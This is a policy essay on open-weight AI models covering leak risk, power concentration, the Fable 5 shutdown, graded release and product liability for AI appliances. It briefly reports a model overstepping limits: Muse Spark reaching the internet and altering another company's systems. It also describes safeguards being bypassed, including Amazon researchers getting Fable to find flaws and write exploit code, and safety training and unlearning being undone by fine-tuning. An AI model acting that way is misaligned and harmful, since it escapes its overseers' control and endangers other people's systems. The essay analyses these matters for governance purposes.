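The more devices a company puts a model on, the more likely it is to lose control of the weights. Suppose each owner has a one in a million chance of extracting the weights and publishing them. With a million devices, the chance that at least one owner does so is about 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent. With ten million devices, it is more than 99.99 percent. One success is enough, because everybody else can then download the weights.

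After a leak, the maker still controls its own products. If AFM 3 Core became public, iPhones would still run the version Apple had signed, and Apple could still update it. But Apple could no longer decide who else uses the model or whether they keep its safeguards, just as if it had published the weights itself. A developer that considers a model too dangerous to publish therefore has nearly as much reason to keep it out of phones and appliances, however well those devices encrypt it.

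## Does open release spread power or shift it?

A company that gives away its model's weights may still be one of the few that can afford to train a better model, and Apple and Samsung still decide what runs on the devices they have sold. Four kinds of power matter for household products, and open release affects each differently.

| Power to | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model | An account with a provider, or the weights and a machine to run them | A toymaker gives a bear a voice |
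| Alter a model | The weights, some data and a little computing | An oven company fine-tunes a model on recipes |
| Train the next model | Many advanced chips, a great deal of data and expert staff | Moonshot trains Kimi K3 |
| Reach customers | Products, shops or websites that people already use | Samsung adds Gemini to refrigerators it sold years ago |

### Who supplies the models that businesses use

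Three providers account for about 88 percent of US businesses' use of language models through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, a company that develops open models and signed the July letter.

Kostanyan took the number from a 2025 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which surveyed about 500 people who make decisions about AI at US companies. Menlo put Anthropic at 40 percent, OpenAI at 27 and Google at 21. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic looks dominant. Reflection gains if that dominance looks dangerous, so neither firm had much reason to question a high figure.

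The estimate may also undercount open models, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers doesn't need a provider's API. And it describes 2025, before open models took a much larger share of the traffic on OpenRouter.

Chinese open models account for much of that growth. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) puts their share of OpenRouter's traffic at 1.2 percent in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent a year later. The second figure was probably a peak, since it exceeds the share Tunguz found for all open models in most of 2025. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) gives about 61 percent for 2026, counting only the most popular models.

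Menlo and OpenRouter describe different customers. Large companies sign contracts with a supplier they trust, while OpenRouter's users can change models in minutes. Open release has clearly spread the power to use a capable model among people who shop around. It has probably done less for large companies, though they now have an alternative if their supplier raises prices or disappears.

### The 19 days without Fable 5

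In June 2026 the US government showed how suddenly a hosted model can become unavailable. On June 9, Anthropic had released its most capable model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few vetted organizations, for finding and fixing security flaws.

On the afternoon of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both versions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone that evening. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models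 kept working. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the United States had applied export controls to the chips that train AI models, but never to a model itself.

The government's letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could write the same demonstration.

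Anthropic ran those tests while it was trying to get the order lifted. If the results are right, the shutdown did little to keep this particular ability from attackers, who could have used another model.

Some observers suspected a political motive for the order. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused a contract that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had provoked the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The company had said that the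 government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The order cut off people the government had no dispute with. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter saying that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

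On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all American. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government early access to its most capable new models, computing power for tests, and prompt notice of serious ways around its safeguards.

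This episode is strong evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic did it within hours and in every country at once, which OpenAI could never do with gpt-oss. But a government with authority over Anthropic made that decision for every user in the world, and Bove writes that investors now have to consider that it might do so again "whenever it sees fit".

That power matters more when users have fewer alternatives. A company whose talking oven relied on Fable could have switched it to Opus 4.8 the same evening, and most families wouldn't have noticed. A security team that needed the strongest model had no equal substitute. If the next order covers all of a developer's models, even the oven company will have to find another supplier.

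If the model's weights are open and stored in the oven, the oven would keep working even if the model's developer were ordered to shut the model off. But the oven company could still be ordered to disable the model with an update.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13 and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 percent, The Next Web reports. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese developer Sakana advertised one "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to the order. But Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order can only have changed when Z.ai released the model and how it promoted it.

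### Altering a model that someone else trained

Of the four powers, open release spreads the power to alter a model the most. Developers have published more than 200,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. Singapore's national model and K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates both build on Qwen. With a closed model, these governments could have adjusted only what the developer allowed.

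But they all start from what Alibaba made. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that Chinese models have the Communist Party's information controls built in, and that these controls spread as people in other countries adopt the models. Someone who has the weights can remove some of these controls. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions censored in China.

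Something the developer left out is harder to notice and correct. O'Brien and colleagues had trouble teaching their filtered models the missing biology afterward. A developer could use the same method to leave out a massacre or a border dispute, and a toymaker who fine-tuned the model on bedtime stories would not restore what was missing. That experiment covered specialized technical knowledge, so well-known history might be harder to filter out and easier to put back.

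The number of derivatives therefore overstates how many independent choices people have. Kotasthane and colleagues quote Mozilla's warning that "a single-origin open commons stops being a commons".

An essay in Lawfare compares Chinese open weights to the subsidized telephone equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia. The equipment was cheap at first, but the country needed years to regain a strong position with its supplier. The essay argues that free weights are likewise useless without the technology around them. The comparison is weaker for household products, because the surrounding technology doesn't have to come from China. PrismML's version of Qwen, for example, runs on iPhones and on American graphics chips.

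### Why openness may leave concentration intact

In a 2023 paper, *Open (For Business)*, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that openness alone doesn't reduce large companies' control over AI. They accept that open models let people inspect, reuse and extend others' work. But building and selling AI also takes computing power, data, human labor and software tools, and a few companies control most of these.

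They add that a company can profit from openness while keeping its position. Meta created PyTorch, for example, and AI software that outsiders write with it fits easily into Meta's own systems. Large companies can also use the word "open" to argue against regulation, even when they publish only part of what others would need to rebuild a model.

The cost of training supports this argument. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million to train a frontier open-weight model in 2026. That is roughly a million times what researchers spent to remove the safety training from a Llama model.

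DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for R1 seems to contradict this, but it covers only the stage that taught an existing model, V3, to reason. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and staff.

Chips are another obstacle. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that leading Chinese founders estimate that China is about two years behind the United States in computing power. Amodei goes further in Anthropic's July statement, writing that China can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips. If he is right, whoever controls the supply of chips strongly influences who trains the next frontier model, however many weights are public.

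Open release does help developers who already have some chips. Chinese labs save money by building on one another's published models, as the technology writer Kevin Xu points out. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the open-model company 01.AI, says that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American ones and produce models 90 to 95 percent as capable six to nine months later. Some of the savings come from distilling closed American models rather than from open release. These developers outnumber the three American companies, but a typical appliance maker won't become one of them.

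### Who reaches the customer

A toymaker with an excellent free model still has to get its toy into shops. Apple and Samsung already have millions of devices in people's homes, and they hold the update keys and any data the devices send back.

Google's Android system is an older example. Anyone can download its basic code, but phone makers also wanted Google's app store, and Google made them install its search app and browser to get it. The European Commission fined the company 4.3 billion euros in 2018 for this and related practices. The free code let more companies build phones, but Google kept much of its control over what people did with them.

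Alibaba has a similar reason to give Qwen away. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, says open models increase demand for computing, which Alibaba rents out. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the quarter that ended in September 2025. Tsai also says companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open ones. If so, open release may favor developers that own a cloud service or another business.

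Models are also becoming easier to replace. Mozilla argues that profits are moving to the "harness", the software that controls what a model can see, remember and do. In a home, the harness might be a hub that holds the family's camera footage and operates the locks. A family could swap one open model for another in an afternoon and still find it hard to leave the company that made the hub.

The distribution of open models may become more concentrated too. In September, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website that more than 18 million people use to share over three million models, for about $12.9 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would support every developer's models and competing chips. Nvidia may not keep this promise, since it could profit from steering users toward models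 that run best on its own hardware. But weights are easy to copy to another site, so Nvidia would have less control over developers than Google has through its app store.

Supporters of open release have two good replies to Widder, West and Whittaker. First, several companies can host the same open model and compete on price, so a customer can switch hosts without giving up the model. Second, even if openness can't break up concentration by itself, restricting it could make concentration worse. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalizing open weights would favor closed systems. Both replies are compatible with the original argument, which is about openness alone and does not rule out other remedies, such as antitrust enforcement.

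### What happens if developers stop publishing

Product makers that rely on open models need someone to keep releasing them. In July 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cited a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release.

On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The center's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later that month, considers how this potential shift away from open weights would affect countries that want their own AI.

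China hasn't stopped open releases. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models if it wanted to.

The draft would not restrict access through websites, apps or APIs. In June, the American government did nearly the opposite when it cut off a hosted model while people kept downloading open ones. If China restricted new weights, a foreign appliance maker could keep using its old model or pay to use the new one on a Chinese server. Paying for access would bring back the dependence it chose open weights to avoid.

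Kotasthane and colleagues predicted in August that Chinese restrictions would begin around late 2028. They expected the government to act after a few companies dominated the Chinese market, foreign users depended on Chinese technology, and models were so cheap that giving them away brought little further advantage. The October draft appeared two years earlier than they predicted, although it may restrict very little.

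Developers may also stop publishing their models for commercial reasons. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in 2024 that publishing a leading model "would very likely be irrational" and was something for companies that had fallen behind. Moonshot has since published several strong models, including Kimi K3. If Yang still believes this, Moonshot might stop once it takes the lead.

If new open releases stopped, household products would be affected later than most. The models that run on phones trail the frontier by about two years, so developers could keep improving them for perhaps that long by distilling the large open models that people already have. Security teams, which need models as strong as their attackers', would fall behind much sooner.

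### Dissidents and the governments they oppose

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes an activist who needs AI to plan a protest by morning. If she uses a hosted model, her questions go to a company, where her government can request them or a spy can steal them. She also may not have a credit card the company accepts. With an open model on her own laptop, she can plan without asking permission or sharing her plans with anyone. Gladstein has spent two years working with the Human Rights Foundation to help activists use AI, so the need is real. But he concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants activists want.

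The police can download the same model as an activist. A security service could use it to search a city's camera footage by description or sort through intercepted messages, and no developer could cut off its access. The service also has more computers than the activist and far more data about her than she has about it. Both could use and alter the model, but the government could do much more with it.

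The authoritarian governments that Amodei fears most, such as China's, can train powerful models of their own, so open release makes little difference to them. A smaller dictatorship or an armed group that can't train a frontier model has much more to gain from it.

A closed model keeps such users out only if its developer refuses them. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred defense contractors from using its models in their government work. If the models' weights had been open, the Pentagon wouldn't have needed Anthropic's permission. But another developer of closed models might have agreed, so a citizen who worries about surveillance would have to trust every developer with a capable enough model to refuse.

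## Can graded release and product law replace the developer's control?

The law can't restore the control a developer gives up by publishing a model. Governments can still influence which models developers publish, and they can hold other companies responsible for what they build. Some people therefore favor a third approach, in which a model's openness depends on its test results and the law places duties on whoever makes each later choice, such as connecting the model to an oven.

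This approach assigns each danger to someone who can reduce it. A developer can test whether a model would help people make weapons, and must do so before publishing it. An oven company can limit how hot the oven gets and how long it stays on, which protects a family whichever AI model the oven runs.

### Letting tests decide how open a model is

*Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, criticizes the lack of a shared standard among developers for deciding what to publish. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make weapons. The same month, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that, according to the report, outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure what Anthropic's weapons tests measure, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no shared standard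 required DeepSeek to check before publishing it.

The report proposes that government AI safety institutes develop the tests and set the limits. A developer would then present a "safety case", a structured argument that backs each claim about the model's safety with evidence. Developers could still release most models openly. If a model exceeded a limit but had clear scientific value, researchers could apply for approval to download it, much as they apply for health data from UK Biobank. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox without receiving the weights. If none of these arrangements were safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

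The report does not specify where the limits should be. Weights downloaded with approval could also leak to the public. Suppose a developer gives the weights to 500 researchers, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. A sandbox avoids this problem, but only because the model in it is hosted rather than downloaded.

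### A procedure for developers

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, turns the idea into a six-stage procedure. In the first stage, risk identification, the developer lists the ways people could misuse the model or have accidents with it.

The developer then sets risk thresholds. A model crosses one when the danger from its abilities, its likely users and the places they run it exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable once hospitals and power companies have better defenses. The developer has to judge an open model by what experts could make it do, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone.

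During risk analysis, the developer runs a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. It repeats the relevant tests whenever it changes the training data, gives the model new tools or chooses a different way to release it.

Risk evaluation sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer can publish a green model with ordinary documentation. A yellow model gets a restricted or gradual release, and a red one stays unpublished until the developer has reduced the risk.

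Risk mitigation includes removing dangerous material from the training data and making safeguards harder to undo. The framework acknowledges that the available safeguards hold up poorly. Researchers have defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" something; they did so by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

The last stage, risk governance, assigns duties within the developer and among the companies that alter, host and deploy the model. Hosting sites are the main place for outsiders to inspect a model after release. But according to the framework, restrictions on a model's use don't reliably carry over when someone uploads an altered copy.

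The framework gives Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a gradual release. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through an API, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its evaluations. The gradual release gave defenders time to prepare, but simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards in Anthropic's later tests. The framework doesn't specify what test result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private, and Z.ai alone made the choice.

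The framework covers only models near the frontier. So for a small model in an oven, the third approach depends almost entirely on the duties of companies later in the supply chain than the developer.

### Responsibility for each choice

Dries Buytaert, who founded Drupal, a free program for running websites, supports open weights. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he argues that the debate pays too much attention to the decision to release a model. He would hold the developer responsible for testing the model and deciding to release it. Sites that distribute weights would be responsible for showing where a file came from and checking that it is intact. Product makers would be responsible for what the model can reach and which of its actions need a person's approval, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

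Buytaert once wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to approve software. He now prefers the way governments regulate cars, because a drug has a few intended uses while a general-purpose AI model has many. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, and drivers need a license. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if that customer then causes a crash.

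Before a government blocks a release, Buytaert would require clear evidence that the model makes mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had made such harm much easier, but he considered it a matter of time.

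The requirement about other countries is very hard to meet. A government acting alone could not justify blocking a model as long as foreign developers keep publishing similar ones, even if every release made matters slightly worse.

A company can also control a product without being able to make it safe. If a model misbehaves once in ten million requests, an oven company that tests 100,000 requests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the fault. A million ovens that each receive five requests a day would produce it every two days on average. Buytaert's principle still works if the company limits what the model can do, because the company can set a maximum temperature without finding the fault.

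### An oven that proves unsafe two years later

Suppose an Italian company fine-tunes a small open-weight model on recipes and installs it in a connected electric oven, which goes on sale in January 2028. In January 2030 several ovens heat up while their owners are out, and one starts a fire. An attacker may have hidden instructions in an online recipe that the oven read, or the model may have misunderstood an ordinary request to keep dinner warm.

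Under EU product safety law, the company is expected to investigate complaints, so it would probably hear about the problem from customers. What it has to report next depends on the cause.

If an attacker was involved, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The oven company would have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, both counted from when it learned of the problem (DLA Piper, 2026). A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

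If the model simply misunderstood somebody, nobody exploited a vulnerability, so these deadlines don't apply. The company would still have to tell national product safety authorities immediately that it had sold a dangerous oven. It might not know for days whether an attacker was involved, so a cautious company would send both reports.

The act covers products that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains. An oven with no data connection would fall outside it. Such an oven is harder to attack, but the company also can't send it a repair.

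The act's main duties begin on December 11, 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026), so they would apply to this oven. They require secure design and free security updates. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says manufacturers remain responsible for vulnerabilities throughout a product's "full operational lifecycle", but the act itself requires less. It lets the manufacturer set a support period, which must reflect how long people are likely to use the product and is normally at least five years. A two-year-old oven is well within that period, but a 12-year-old one might not be.

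The company has to arrange the repair, even if the flaw came from the model's developer. It must report a vulnerability in the model to whoever maintains it, but it can't count on the developer for a fix. Because the weights are open, the company can retrain or replace the model without the developer's help. It would be faster to change the oven's ordinary software so that the oven never heats up until someone presses a button.

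If too many ovens stay offline and miss the update, authorities can order a recall. Owners would then generally be able to choose from at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and refund. A company that breaks the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A fine has little effect on a company that has closed. The act requires a manufacturer that is going out of business to warn authorities and, as far as possible, its customers. It doesn't require the company to hand over the key used to sign updates, so the ovens' owners may receive no updates after the warning.

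### Who pays for the fire

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the family can claim compensation from the oven company without proving that it was careless. They have to show that the oven was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Nohilly explains that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An oven that heats itself in an empty house probably lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

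A family might find it impossible to prove what went wrong inside a model, since even the model's developer may not know. The directive therefore gives claimants access to evidence and, in some cases, lets courts presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that the company can try to disprove the presumption. The company's records of tests and updates would then be important evidence.

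The company is also liable for a defect caused by its own update, or by its failure to send an update that safety required, even if the oven was safe when it left the factory. It may have a defense if nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can limit that defense.

Compensation covers injuries, psychological harm and property damage of any amount, according to Inside Privacy. It doesn't cover the defective oven itself, which falls under consumer sales law. The minimum guarantee under that law lasts two years, so the family's might have just expired. The recall remedies would still apply.

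The model's developer may not have to pay damages, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity and makes the manufacturer that builds it into a product liable. A university that published a model would probably be exempt. Alibaba gives its Qwen models away but earns money by renting out computers that run them, and a court might have to decide whether that makes the release commercial.

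This arrangement gives the oven company a strong reason to choose its model carefully. It could also push small companies away from open weights. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that companies that host a model for customers may offer contractual protection and support. A cautious oven company might pay for that protection even if a free model worked just as well.

Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026) predicts that when a manufacturer is outside the EU, claims will first reach importers and online platforms, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Platforms aren't liable for everything they list, so a family that ordered an oven directly from an overseas seller might have a valid claim but be unable to collect from anyone.

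### Why the date of sale matters

The oven in this example went on sale late enough for all of these rules to apply, but an earlier one would have less protection. The relevant date is when the manufacturer or importer first supplies the individual oven for sale in the EU, which can be months before a family buys it.

| First supplied in the EU | Must report exploited flaws | Must meet new design and update rules | New liability rules |
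|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| June 2027 | Yes | No | Yes |
| January 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty extends to products sold before the rest of the act applies. A company could therefore have to report that attackers are exploiting a flaw in an oven it sold in 2026, yet have no duty under the act to fix the flaw. Skadden thinks the reports may still increase the pressure on the company to fix it.

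Reed Smith explains that, after a recent correction, the liability directive applies to products supplied after December 8, 2026, rather than after December 9. Many older articles therefore give the wrong starting date.

Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and some won't be ready. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker found that many governments were behind. Until a country passes its own law, a family there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a lawsuit against a private company.

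A substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new liability rules, according to Jones Day (2026). If Samsung added a much more capable assistant to its 2021 refrigerators in 2027, for example, it might take on liability it would otherwise avoid. An ordinary security fix is less likely to count. The rule makes sense, because a new assistant can create new dangers, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to leave old products as they are.

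### Where the AI Act fits

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some of their duties, mainly preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that use the model. They still have to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

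A company that alters a model can become its legal provider when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai. The European Commission's guidelines suggest checking whether the alteration used more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

The oven company would fall far below that threshold. Suppose the developer trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, and the company fine-tuned it on 100,000 recipes and conversations of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens. Computing is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so fine-tuning would take about 1/720,000 as much computing as the original training. The company would have to do 240,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold.

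That is sensible for a recipe assistant, but the amount of computing used to change a model is a poor measure of the danger. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the computing that trained it. The wider test about capabilities and risk might cover such a change, but anyone who removes safeguards to commit a crime is unlikely to register as a provider.

The act also lets the Commission require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That could work within hours for a hosted model, but if the model is open, copies elsewhere would remain after the developer took the file off its own page.

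### Britain and the United States

Since April 2024, Britain has required makers of connected consumer products to say how long they will provide security updates. The same rules ban easily guessed default passwords and require a way for people to report security problems. A manufacturer can't shorten the update period after publishing it, but there is no minimum, so an oven company that promised six months of updates and then stopped would have complied. In this example, the British family could learn before buying that the oven's updates would end before 2030, while a family in the EU could generally expect them to continue.

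If the oven caused a fire, Britain's existing product liability law would let the family claim without proving carelessness, much as older EU law does. Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU's new directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A family in Belfast could therefore have better access to evidence than a family in Birmingham with the same oven.

The United States has no general federal requirement to update connected appliances or to state how long updates will last. But manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers generally must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product defect could create a substantial hazard. This rule applies whether an oven turned on because of an attack or a misunderstanding. The commission can order a recall, although companies usually agree to one.

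Under state product liability law, a family can usually sue over a defective oven without proving negligence, but courts are still deciding when software alone counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to go ahead. If courts elsewhere agree, developers could face claims over models that aren't part of a physical product. The developer of a free model would probably argue that the oven company chose how to use it.

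When a manufacturer is overseas, American regulators also try to hold domestic companies responsible for its products. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that Amazon was responsible for recalls of dangerous products that other sellers shipped through its warehouses, and Amazon sued to overturn the decision.

Product law in all three places depends on companies wanting to keep selling their products. It doesn't restrain a criminal who downloads the oven's model to practice attacks on it. To stop that person, a government would have to prevent access to the model itself.

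### Can a government ban a model?

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that graded release and product law can replace the developer's control. MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a group, but wants every highly capable model to undergo a safety review and the government to ban those that fail. The current American review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

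Meta's plans show why MacCarthy finds that exclusion absurd. During a security test, a tester's configuration mistake let Meta's closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion, version 1.2 would get less scrutiny than a closed model that Meta could switch off, even though Meta could never withdraw the weights once they were published.

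A ban would work through the businesses that make models easy to get and run. The US government can order Hugging Face to remove a model and forbid Amazon, Google and Microsoft from running it on their servers. MacCarthy acknowledges some people would still get the model, but thinks ordinary companies would avoid one available only from illegal sources.

A ban would work best against very large models. Downloading the 1.4 TB Kimi K3 over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 31 hours, and holding it in memory would take at least 18 Nvidia H100 processors, costing about $450,000. Most people who wanted to run it at a reasonable speed would have to rent a server. A ban would be harder to enforce against a 4 GB model for phones, which downloads in a little over five minutes and fits on any USB stick. Since the most capable models are usually the largest, this limit is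 less serious than it sounds, until someone distills the banned model into a small one.

Enforcement would also be harder than deleting a file. A hosting site can automatically recognize an exact copy of a model, but compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the file. A cloud company would have to inspect what its customers run or find out who they are. Neither an order to American cloud companies nor a raid on an American data center would stop a server in another country.

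MacCarthy proposes international cooperation, especially with China, and making safety reviews a condition of selling models in the United States. That condition could influence Moonshot or Alibaba if they wanted American customers, but not a developer that gives its model away and doesn't care who uses it. Officials in Washington have acknowledged they can't realistically remove models people have already downloaded, according to Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*.

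So far the government has chosen narrower measures. Zhou reports that these include bans on government purchases of Chinese models. Such a ban is easy to enforce because the government is the buyer.

Governments can also keep a model out of imported products. A 2025 American rule bars certain software with links to China or Russia from cars, starting with the 2027 model year. A similar rule for appliances would affect any manufacturer selling in the United States, including foreign ones. Inspectors would need a way to tell which model was inside an oven, and the rule would not cover the same model on a laptop.

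### Export controls

The United States tried export controls on model weights in January 2025. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and excluded open-weight models, as King & Spalding explains. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply.

The exclusion followed a long-standing principle that American export rules don't cover material anyone can freely obtain. As a result, a developer would have needed a license to send its secret weights to some foreign companies, but not to publish them. *The Open Weight Paradox* is named after this odd result.

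Export controls work much better on hosted models, as Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 showed. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work on open models, "but only at the right chokepoints". The clearest chokepoint is before publication, when one American company still has the only copies. Controls on advanced chips act even earlier, by limiting who can train such a model.

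An article in Just Security predicts that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective" and recommends choosing how to release each model based on its risk. Export controls would also not cover Americans who misuse a model at home.

A rule that required American developers to get permission before publishing would face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free speech protections anyway. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in a case about encryption software that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a weights file that way, so the ruling may not help developers much.

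China can act at the same early point with its own developers. If the final version of its October 2026 export controls keeps the exemption for technology that is already public, the Italian company could keep using its model. But a corrected version might count as a new export, and even a simplified license could delay the repair to the ovens' model.

### A safe harbor in exchange for open models

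The United States could also encourage the kind of open release it wants. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that Congress give the leading labs the protection they want from antitrust claims when they cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

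This is a form of graded release that rewards labs with antitrust protection. An oven company could plan updates around the schedule instead of relying on a developer's goodwill. But the labs would have to want the protection enough to accept the deal, and it would give Chinese developers no reason to submit to an evaluation.

The proposal would not shield developers from lawsuits over harm. A safe harbor from such lawsuits could persuade cautious companies to publish more models, and the EU's exclusion for noncommercial open-source software already works somewhat like one. But a safe harbor that also covered large companies would remove one of their financial reasons to test a model before release. A government could reduce that problem by protecting only developers whose models had passed an outside evaluation, though a developer willing to risk being sued could still publish a model that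 failed.
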